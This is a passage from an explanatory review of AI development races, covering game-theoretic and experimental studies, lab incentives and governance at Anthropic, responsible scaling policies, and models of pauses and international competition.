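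In a very long race, the prize is too distant to matter, and the labs' earnings come from the market. Han and colleagues find that selection can then produce too much caution. With $b$ at 4, $c$ at 1 and nobody checking on the labs, two safe labs earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe labs earn $2(1-p)$ each at a risk of $p$. Labs therefore earn more if both are unsafe when the risk is below 50%, but the conditional strategy beats the unsafe one at any risk above 25%. Between those values, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking.

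This happens because the model never exposes a conditional lab to a setback when it meets an unsafe rival, even though the conditional lab is itself unsafe in every round after the first. It therefore gets the income of an unsafe lab without the risk. When the paper extends the model so that the unsafe lab's setback hits its rival equally hard, the conditional strategy's threshold rises to 50% and the gap closes. Sharing the setback changes almost nothing in short races, because a safe lab that has lost the prize has little else to lose.

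Selection gives a systemic explanation that doesn't assume greedy or reckless labs, but it requires many labs and a long time. The paper's results describe where a population of a hundred labs spends most of its time over a very long run, whereas the race at the frontier involves a handful of companies and may be decided in a few years. Selection also depends on some labs failing while others watch, so, like the waiting game of Choi and colleagues, it fits ordinary AI products better than a catastrophe.

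### Labs with unequal connections

In the basic model, each lab is equally likely to race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places the labs on a network, where each lab races against and imitates only its neighbours. A square grid, which gives every lab the same number of neighbours, made hardly any difference. In short races, unsafe play fell substantially when a few labs had very many links, and it fell further when a lab's neighbours also tended to be linked to each other.

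Some arithmetic suggests why. At a risk of 50%, an unsafe hub with 40 links earns 40 × 75, or 3,000, a round while its neighbours are safe. They earn far less, so they copy it, and its income drops to 40 × 37.5, or 1,500. A safe hub whose neighbours have copied it earns 40 × 50, or 2,000. The unsafe hub's advantage depends on having safe neighbours, so it disappears once they copy the hub. When two hubs compare incomes after this copying, the safe one looks more successful.

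This explanation fits another of the paper's findings, that the benefit depends on adding up each lab's income over all its races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues instead divided income by the number of links, as if each link were costly to maintain, the results were roughly the same as without hubs. So unequal connections reduce unsafe play only when the well-connected labs are also much richer.

They also fixed some labs as permanently safe, whatever their rivals earned, beginning with the best connected. In short races in the dilemma zone, making the hubs safe sharply reduced unsafe play everywhere, while adding less connected labs afterwards had little further effect. In long races, fixing only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, as safe was usually enough to make every lab safe, including in cases where the labs would have earned more by taking risks.

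So even in a model driven by selection, one lab's decision can matter a great deal if the lab is large, others imitate it, and it never changes its strategy. It is doubtful that frontier AI has such a lab. The leading companies mostly compete directly with one another, which is closer to the original model, where every player competes with every other. A company that stayed safe while its rivals won the prize would also need owners willing to accept the loss.

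### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of this race with human players. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company facing one anonymous competitor.

In every round, both players chose a safe move, worth one step, or an unsafe move, worth 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied took half each. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. Its probability was the share of the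 winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who finished behind kept the points from each round.

The maximum risk changes the game a good deal for players who follow a fixed policy. These are average total earnings, from the paper's formulas:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
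| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, unsafe play is better for each player and slightly better for both together. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form an assurance game. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, that people would play safely more often at 90% than at 60%, and that each person's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often that person played unsafely.

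The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Their choice of gamble was not significantly related to how they played.

The rules of the game suggest one reason why the level of risk mattered so little. A player who makes a single unsafe move against an always-safe rival finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Over nine rounds, the average length of a race, this is worth about 103 points at a maximum risk of 60% and 99 points at 90%, compared with about 59 for staying safe. Because the risk depends on the share of unsafe moves, the temptation to take a small lead is nearly the same in both versions. (The paper does not test this explanation.)

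Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing that people weren't behaving as their model predicted. Unsafe play was higher in that version, at 64%. But they ran the three versions at different times, and the players differed too. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version, 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. When the analysis controlled for nationality and other traits, the differences between the versions were no longer statistically significant.

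### What the rival did last

The data supported neither prediction, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players were more likely to play unsafely after their competitor had done so. The next table shows how the associations of unsafe play with the competitor's earlier unsafe play and with being ahead changed with the statistical model. Positive numbers mean more unsafe play.

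| Statistical model | Rival's last move was unsafe | Each step further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor separately | 0.86 (p < 0.001) | 0.11 (p < 0.1) |
| Factors allowed to interact | 0.64 (p = 0.001) | −0.24 (p = 0.11) |
| The same, plus the player's first move | 0.61 (p = 0.002) | −0.30 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered model | 0.28 (p = 0.057) | −0.29 (p = 0.064) |

With a coefficient of 0.61, the odds of an unsafe move are about 1.8 times as high after the rival makes one, so a player with an otherwise even chance of being unsafe would have a 65% chance. In the preregistered model, that chance is 57%, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. That model allows some pairs to be more unsafe overall than others, so part of the larger coefficient may reflect differences between pairs rather than reactions from one round to the next.

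The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When each factor enters separately, players who are further ahead are, if anything, slightly more unsafe. In the models with interactions, being further ahead goes with less unsafe play only when both players have just been safe. After a player's own unsafe move, it goes with more unsafe play. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate.

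These results favour situation over disposition as an explanation for unsafe behaviour, since the rival's behaviour helped predict it and the player's measured disposition did not. But a single choice among gambles is a crude measure of disposition. Players who opened with an unsafe move were somewhat more likely to be unsafe later, which may reflect a disposition the gambles didn't capture. More importantly, every player had a rival. Without a comparison group that played alone or for a smaller prize, it is impossible to tell how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

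An exploratory finding is also weaker than a confirmed prediction, because researchers who try enough combinations of factors will find some that look significant by chance. The association with the rival's move appears in every model and agrees with decades of experiments on repeated dilemmas, so it is probably real for this game. It is much less certain to hold for AI companies. The players were strangers with a few pounds at stake for about 20 minutes, they had no staff or investors, and they couldn't talk to each other. Their setbacks hurt only themselves, so the experiment has no hazard externality.

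The results also pose a problem for the theory of selection. With strong selection, the evolutionary model predicts that nearly everyone will play unsafely at 10% and 60% and safely at 90%. To match the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation almost insensitive to earnings and let players switch strategies at random more often. A model with that much randomness predicts middling rates of unsafe play almost regardless of the incentives, so its fit to the data does not strongly support it.

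### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player race and compared them with the human players. The models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three Gemini Flash models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Most are their makers' smaller and cheaper models.

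Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Sonnet 5 22%, Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The models also reacted to the level of risk in different ways. Pham and colleagues give these rates for five of them, with the human rates from the second round on added for comparison:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
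|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, which is what Fernández Domingos and Han had expected people to do. Opus 5 shifted more sharply, choosing the unsafe move almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk.

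The models differed from people most in how varied their play was. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Opus 5 used only two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano closely matched the average human rate, but more than half of its play fitted none of the patterns. A simulated industry made up of copies of one model would therefore leave out most of the differences between players, even if its average matched the human one.

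The models also responded to different features of the race. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move from five facts, and measured how heavily the predictions relied on each. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people and 51% for Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose moves depended more on its position. Opus 5's weight of 43% overstates how much it reacted to its rival. It was playing a copy of itself, and both copies responded to the level of risk in the same way, so each one's moves predicted the other's.

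Unsafe play by the models rose by between 51 and 98 percentage points when the researchers' instructions described the company's executive as very keen on risk instead of very averse to it. This doesn't show that the models have stronger characters than people do, because an instruction repeated throughout a game is different from a lasting trait.

It is unclear whether the models understood the race. The main test of understanding used a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected earnings only 17% of the time. Its choices could also change when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters. Opus 5 may not have these difficulties, but these tests don't establish that.

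### More than two companies

Only the two small OpenAI models played races with three, four or five companies. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's unsafe rate rose or fell steadily as the number of companies grew.

This does little to settle the disagreement between models in which more rivals increase the danger and those in which they reduce it. There were only ten races for each combination of language model, group size and level of risk. The payoffs also changed with the number of companies. When everyone is safe, each company earns about 0.33 a round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four and loses 0.2 in a group of five. A change in behaviour could therefore come from the lower rewards for safety rather than the number of rivals.

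The effect of falling behind was also inconsistent. When given no description of its executive's character, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. When told that its executive liked risk, it was unsafe 63% of the time in the lead and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurs because companies that have already been unsafe tend to end up in front. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made little difference.

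### People playing companies and governments

Players in all these experiments can only choose a speed, but role-playing exercises give them many more options. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, held over four years, in which people act as the heads of AI companies and governments. The players can negotiate, so the games combine pressures that the formal models treat separately.

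Several outcomes recurred across games. Races between the players were destabilising, and company interests often clashed with national ones. Players reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity became important because a lead is worth less if rivals can steal it. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

The people who ran the games observed these patterns without comparing groups that played under different rules. The designers had to decide in advance how fast AI would advance, how dangerous it would be and how players could respond, so a game in which racing ends badly partly reflects those decisions. The games are better at revealing moves that a formal model has left out, such as theft or a broken treaty, than at showing how likely those moves are. Testing whether the number of companies or the freedom to negotiate changes the result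 would require many games that differed only in that respect.

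## Inside the lab: owners, staff and written commitments

In those role-playing games, one person often decides for a whole company. The formal models also treat each lab as a single decision-maker. But a real lab's owners, executives and researchers want different things, and each responds to whatever the lab pays or praises them for. A lab can therefore do something that few people inside it would have chosen.

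How much this explains the race depends on where the incentives come from. If managers chase growth only because rivals do, the organisation is passing outside pressure on to the people who make decisions. If they would chase growth anyway, the organisation is itself a cause, and the haste would continue even if the rivalry ended.

### Why owners might reward sales

Economists worked out a version of the channel in the 1980s. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, asked what owners should tell their managers to maximise. An owner with rivals can sometimes make more profit by rewarding the manager for something other than profit, a practice called strategic delegation.

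Suppose two firms sell the same product. The margin on each unit (price minus cost) is 30 minus the total number of units sold. If each manager maximises their own firm's profit, each firm makes 10 units at a margin of 10 and earns 100.

Now suppose the owners of firm A also give their manager a bonus of 6 for every unit sold, and cut her basic salary so that her total pay stays the same. She behaves as if each unit cost 6 less to make, and raises output to 14. Firm B sees this coming and cuts its own output to 8, because extra units would now sell for less. The margin falls to 8, so A earns 112 and B earns 64. In general, with bonuses of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, firm A makes $(30 + 2\theta_A - \theta_B)/3$ units. The owners' profits are:

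| | B rewards profit only | B adds a sales bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **A rewards profit only** | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| **A adds a sales bonus** | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the owners. Both add the bonus, so each firm makes 12 units and earns 72. The figure of 6 also comes from the model, as the only bonus that neither owner would want to change once both have set it.

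The owners pay bonuses here because they face a rival, since a monopolist would lose profit by paying them. The bonuses then intensify the competition. If the owners agreed to abolish bonuses, output would fall from 12 units each to 10. If the two firms merged and dropped the bonuses, it would fall to 7.5 each. But if they merged and kept the bonuses out of habit, each would still produce 9. An incentive adopted in response to rivals can therefore remain after the rivalry ends and raise output on its own.

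The bonus also works only if B knows about it. If A's owners introduced it secretly, B would go on making 10 units, A's manager would make 13, and A would earn 91 instead of 100.

The result reverses when firms compete on price. Suppose each firm's unit sales equal 33 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and neither firm has any costs. If managers maximise profit, both firms charge 22 and earn 484. The owners do best to penalise their managers by 3 for every unit sold, which raises both prices to 24 and both profits to 504. The penalty raises profits because each firm responds to a higher rival price by raising its own, whereas in the first example the rival responded to aggression by backing off.

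These models describe ordinary firms and leave out the risk of catastrophe, and what they imply for AI labs depends on how a rival lab reacts. If the rival backs off when a competitor speeds up, owners gain by appointing aggressive managers. If the rival responds to restraint with restraint, as it does when one firm commits to safety in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, owners can gain by appointing someone more cautious than they are. A safety-minded chief executive might then suit even owners who care only about money, provided they can't easily replace her. If they could replace her as soon as a rival drew level, the rival would expect them to do so and would have less reason to hold back.

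### Work that is hard to count

An organisation can also neglect safety when it has no rivals. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied employees who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. In one of their examples, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores have a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

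A small invented example shows how this could work in a lab. A researcher can work on launches or on safety. She cares about both, and a unit of either is worth 6 to her without any bonus. The effort of an extra unit equals the amount she is already doing of that work plus half the amount she is doing of the other, because each tires her for the other. She works until the effort of one more unit outweighs its value:

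| Bonus per unit of launch work | Launch work | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 |

She cares about safety as much in the bottom row as in the top one. If the lab could measure her safety work as well as her other work, and paid 3 for a unit of either, she would do 6 units of each. Labs usually can't measure safety work that well, because an accident that doesn't happen leaves little evidence. Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

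Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when important work is hard to measure, an employer may do best with weak bonuses or a flat salary, even though people then do less of the measurable work. The employer can also put the hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. A lab could have a safety team with no launch bonuses, although the team would still need compute and approval from managers with launch targets.

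This cause is organisational, since a monopolist that rewarded launches would have the same problem. Competition can make it worse. Suppose a lab would pay a launch bonus of 3 without rivals, and competition raises it to 6. Safety work falls from 4 units with no bonus to zero with a bonus of 6. Ending the competition would lower the bonus to 3 and restore only 2 units.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a legal article, also lists managers' short-term incentives among the factors that push firms away from a sensible level of care. Trout treats these incentives separately from competition. He also finds a race for market share and overconfidence among founders in frontier AI. The overconfidence would make a lab hasty even if its bonuses were perfectly designed.

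Insurance could correct some of this. If insurers charge careless labs higher premiums, part of the hidden safety work shows up as a figure in the budget. But insurers also compete with each other, and may underprice risk to win business. Trout therefore prefers one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its policyholders), and doubts that it would form without a legal mandate. He works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the answer, but the worry about underpricing is a criticism of insurers in general.

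### What shareholders can and cannot do at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were concerned that it was not on a path to develop AI safely. Their company has tried harder than most to limit what its investors can demand, and it has had many investors since its stock market listing on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the listing, at $83 a share, was the biggest in history and raised more than $107 billion. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day.

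Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders thought this wasn't enough, because the form doesn't make directors answerable to the public or give them a reason to act on its behalf. The company therefore created a trust whose members have no financial stake in it. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the Trust elects four of the seven directors. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the arrangement, notes that its appointees became a majority only in April 2026.

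Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and decide by majority how to cast it. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders have "zero voice". The complaint is fair even though public shareholders have 49.9% of the votes, because they can't win a vote that the founders oppose.

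The Trust's power also has limits. It has to act through the directors it elects and can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he thinks looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The membership of the board's safety and risk committee gives some support to that view. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The trustees, however, are supposed to include people with expertise in AI safety.

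So the structure protects the founders from shareholders, who can't vote them out for slowing down. It also gives the Trust some protection against the founders. The Trust's directors could resist if the founders want to race, but how long they could hold out is uncertain.

Neither protection removes the need for money. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, almost all of it for computing power and infrastructure, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. Thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that most of the company's cloud agreements are noncancelable. An idle chip therefore costs as much as a busy one, so using more compute seems cheap to a manager, much as it did with the sales bonus in the first example. Rivals can also read about the contracts in the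 prospectus, and the contracts can intimidate them even if nobody signed them for that purpose.

The share price is another source of pressure. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall costs each of them about $2 billion on paper. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so only about $0.4 billion of that loss would be their own. The pledge weakens their personal motive to protect the share price, but a founder who wants to do good with the pledged shares also has a charitable one.

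Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. They now have a public measure of the company's success, the share price, which responds to revenue every quarter and to safety mainly after something has gone wrong. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the listing has strengthened the reward for measurable work.

In the prospectus, the company warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. This makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't told, but it doesn't oblige the company to delay anything.

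### Staff who sign and staff who leave

Employees can put pressure on their lab. In July 2026, 1,386 people working at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. It warns that AI capabilities may accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that "each company—and country" is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research.

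This is evidence for the systemic explanation from people who see the inside of the labs, including some who run them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. If even they feel unable to slow down alone, the pressure can't come only from bosses who ignore their staff.

However, people at a company have a reason to blame the competition for what their company does. The signatories ask a government to act but ask nothing of their employers. They are also not a random sample. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees in September, they would have made up about a quarter of its staff.

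In a personal comment, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gives a different reason for signing the statement. He says it helps create common knowledge that labs may need a way to coordinate, and that he would like them to start designing one voluntarily. His reasoning makes sense if the race is an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

A few employees have gone further and resigned. Business Standard reports that Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, left in September 2026, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Jon Benton had left Anthropic shortly before and criticised AI companies for underinvesting in safety. Coxon's warning was about the race, but the underinvestment Benton criticised could be a failure of the organisation even without one.

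Resignations can alert the public, but they also change who is left to decide. Suppose nine people, ranked from most to least cautious, decide on a launch by majority vote. The fifth person's vote determines the outcome. If the two most cautious people resign and nobody replaces them, seven remain, and the deciding vote passes to the person who was sixth. The group is now more willing to launch, although nobody in it has changed her mind. Repeated resignations of this kind can by themselves make a lab hastier.

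The threat of leaving can have the opposite effect. Labs compete for researchers as well as customers, and if good researchers prefer a careful employer, that competition favours careful labs. Two resignations can't show which effect is stronger. It would help to know whether labs that lose cautious staff launch sooner afterwards, and whether those staff move to more careful labs or leave the field.

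### Policies with a clause about rivals

A written policy could in principle hold a lab steady while its owners and staff change. The main ones, however, make allowance for competitors.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

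The condition about overall risk is the but-for test with the rival's behaviour held fixed. In the earlier example of two labs that would each build a dangerous system with a probability of 90%, the first added 90 percentage points of risk and the second only 9. A lab that always counts itself as the second will therefore find its own contribution small. The requirement to stay more protective is a better safeguard. If every lab kept to it, standards could not spiral downwards, because two labs can't each be stricter than the other. But each lab judges for itself how its safeguards compare with a rival's, and can easily overrate its own.

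Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has moved further in this direction. The October 2024 version already let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

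The models differ on whether a commitment to pause should depend on having a lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a one-off race, a bigger lead makes the leader act more safely, which fits the new policy. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, however, a bigger lead can stop the leader from slowing down when the danger is moderate. If two labs are level, neither has a significant lead, so a clause like Anthropic's doesn't require either to pause, even if each would gladly pause alongside the other. A promise to pause whenever the rival does would suit that situation better.

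The February 2026 change is fairly strong evidence that outside pressure affects a lab's written rules, since the new condition refers to competitors. It also shows how little the old pledge bound Anthropic, which could withdraw it by publishing a new version. In a one-off race, a leader's promise of safety makes the rival safer only because the leader can't withdraw it.

### Limits on danger and on delay

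In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out what a lab could achieve if it obeyed a binding rule. He does not model the rival. As in his racing paper, he assumes an 18-month takeoff and a 75% risk at full speed. The rule can include two promises. A ceiling limits the hazard in any month to about 1.6% for each of three companies. A deadline requires every stage of capability to arrive no more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake.

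The two promises can conflict. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the lab has to halve the hazard almost six times. Under Gan's assumptions, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab puts all its compute into safety research, which makes 17.2 months in total. The lab has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and a permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the lab cannot keep both promises, whatever rule it follows.

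A ceiling without a deadline commits the lab to a delay of unknown length. Gan sets the ceiling so that a lab that slows down just enough to respect it takes 12 months. If safety research is half as productive, the delay is 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, 52 months. A pledge to pause until safeguards are adequate is also open-ended. A clause about losing the lead in effect adds a deadline, and under Anthropic's new policy the deadline takes precedence when the two conflict.

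A lab can instead promise fixed shares of compute to capability and safety research. This makes the dates predictable but leaves the danger uncertain. In one of Gan's examples, the lab limits capability research to 7.7% of compute and gives 25% to safety, which delays the finish by a year. If the safety research proved useless, this rule would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer with dangerous systems.

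Under the rule that performs best in the paper, the lab devotes all its compute to safety for some months and then follows its original development path. Because compute quadruples in a year, a lab that waits a year can repeat that path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The lab can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, nobody knows whether any rule would work.

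Policies that tell a lab to stop once tests find a dangerous capability may start the pause too late. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start, with research compute moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. After about month 16, even a short pause with safety research at its usual level raises the risk, because the existing system is already dangerous and there is little development left to protect. Waiting helps if stronger systems make safety research much more productive and early lessons lose their value. If research becomes three times as productive and half of what the lab learns fades, the best time to start is month 9, but this lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%.

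If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version of this rule that takes the least value from customers requires 7.5 months of safety work before development resumes. It leaves a risk of 8%, and customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. But they get nothing during those 7.5 months, and over the first two years they lose about half the value. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 7.5 months without customers would cost the company about $42 billion. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, so it could probably survive the gap. Winning back the customers might be harder, though the model assumes they return.

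The 8% also assumes that the rule covers every lab. If only one of three labs adopts it, each lab is responsible for a third of the hazard, and the other two carry on at full speed, the risk is about 61%. This figure combines the results of Gan's two papers. The lab that adopted the rule could face this risk even after keeping its promise perfectly and giving up two and a half quarters of revenue.

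A lab acting alone may not be able to delay for 12 months either. Gan takes that figure from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival country would need to catch up if the leading one stopped, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been roughly level since 2023. If a lab can delay for only three months, the same formula requires safety research to be at least 82% as productive as assumed, instead of 57%. A rule that bound all the labs in one country would remove this problem among them, but foreign labs could still catch up.

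## States: does a domestic conclusion survive a foreign rival?

In Gan's model of the prize and the shared danger, a rule binding every lab lowered the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, because labs could slow almost to a stop without losing ground to each other. A domestic rule would not stop them from losing ground to a lab abroad. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country, which starts six months behind and races regardless of what the first does. If the leading country keeps to the same rule, the follower overtakes it after about 14 months.

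### A national rule and a racing follower

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's findings, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month, diffusion closes a fraction $\delta$ of the capability gap $G$. If the follower's own research adds $a$ a month and the leader stops, the follower catches up in

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. Diffusion weakens as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy, so the last stretch is slow. If diffusion supplies about four fifths of its progress, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan takes the six and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgement and works back to the four fifths, which nobody has measured.

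To stay ahead until it finishes, the leading country has to put at least 0.85% of its compute into capability research. These are the risks for several rules it might adopt while the follower races:

| Rule in the leading country | Global risk | From the leader | From the follower | Global risk if the follower also runs to the finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
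| 2.5% of compute for research | 57% | 24% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.85% of compute for research | 72% | 13% | 59% | 72% |
| Monthly limit on hazard | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Research may use only older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

If the labs' safety spending stays the same, 2.5% is the best constant share that keeps the lead. It removes 23 points of risk, whereas the common rule removed 69 when there was no foreign rival. Slowing down further makes the leader safer but gives the follower more time to cause a catastrophe.

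With a foreign follower, the last two rules do worse than no rule, although without one they would lower the risk from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower can draw close at a high level of capability.

The first column of risks assumes that the danger ends in both countries once the leader finishes, perhaps because the leader uses its AI to stop the other programme. If the follower keeps going and finishes too, the risk with the 12-month pause is 94% instead of 29%. Gan states this assumption openly, but most of the gains in the table depend on it.

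### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets both states choose when to use a risky technology, whereas the follower in Gan's model makes no decisions. The first state to use the technology successfully gains a decisive strategic advantage.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. At level 3 it can deploy the technology safely and win. Before that, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The winner gets 0, the loser gets $-e$, and both get $-1$ in a disaster, where $e$ is enmity, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race.

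Suppose a laggard at level 1 will lose unless it acts now, and its enmity is 0.3, so losing is worth −0.30. If it deploys, there is a 50% chance that nothing happens and it loses. If the chance of disaster is 10%, deploying is worth −0.10 − 0.5 × 0.3, or −0.25, which is better than waiting. If the chance of disaster is 20%, deploying is worth −0.35, so the laggard waits. In this simplified case, it deploys whenever the chance of disaster is below 15%. In the full model, where the race can continue and the leader can act first, Stafford and colleagues put the threshold at about 17%.

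A safer technology can therefore make the race more dangerous. The next table keeps enmity at 0.3 and the risk of the weaker version at 5%, and starts with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1. The overall risks follow from the paper's parameters, for the least dangerous equilibrium in each case:

| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
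| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If it catches up, both deploy the most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most powerful version at once | 17% |

Cutting the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% more than quadruples the risk of the whole race. In Gan's domestic model, faster racing cancelled only about a quarter of the benefit of extra safety research. The results differ partly because states in this model choose among a few versions, so a small improvement can lead them to deploy instead of waiting.

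Whether a close race is safer than an unequal one depends on enmity. In the top row, the risk rises from 4% to 9% if the laggard catches up, because it had been waiting and now deploys. A hostile laggard behaves differently. Take another set of the paper's parameters, with an enmity of 0.95. A laggard's attempt causes a disaster 11% of the time and wins only 3% of the time, but it still gambles because losing is almost as bad for it as disaster. The overall risk is then about 41%. If the laggard catches up, it can deploy the same capability with a 1% risk of disaster, and the overall risk falls to 7%. (These figures also follow from the paper's rules.)

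A domestic slowdown that lets a rival catch up can reduce the danger between bitter enemies and increase it between milder ones. Stafford and colleagues warn against using this result to decide which great power to help. They think reducing enmity, or dissuading both sides from deploying, may work better.

### What rivals know about each other

The model assumes that states can see each other's knowledge levels, which is an optimistic assumption for AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that two governments may disagree about who is ahead.

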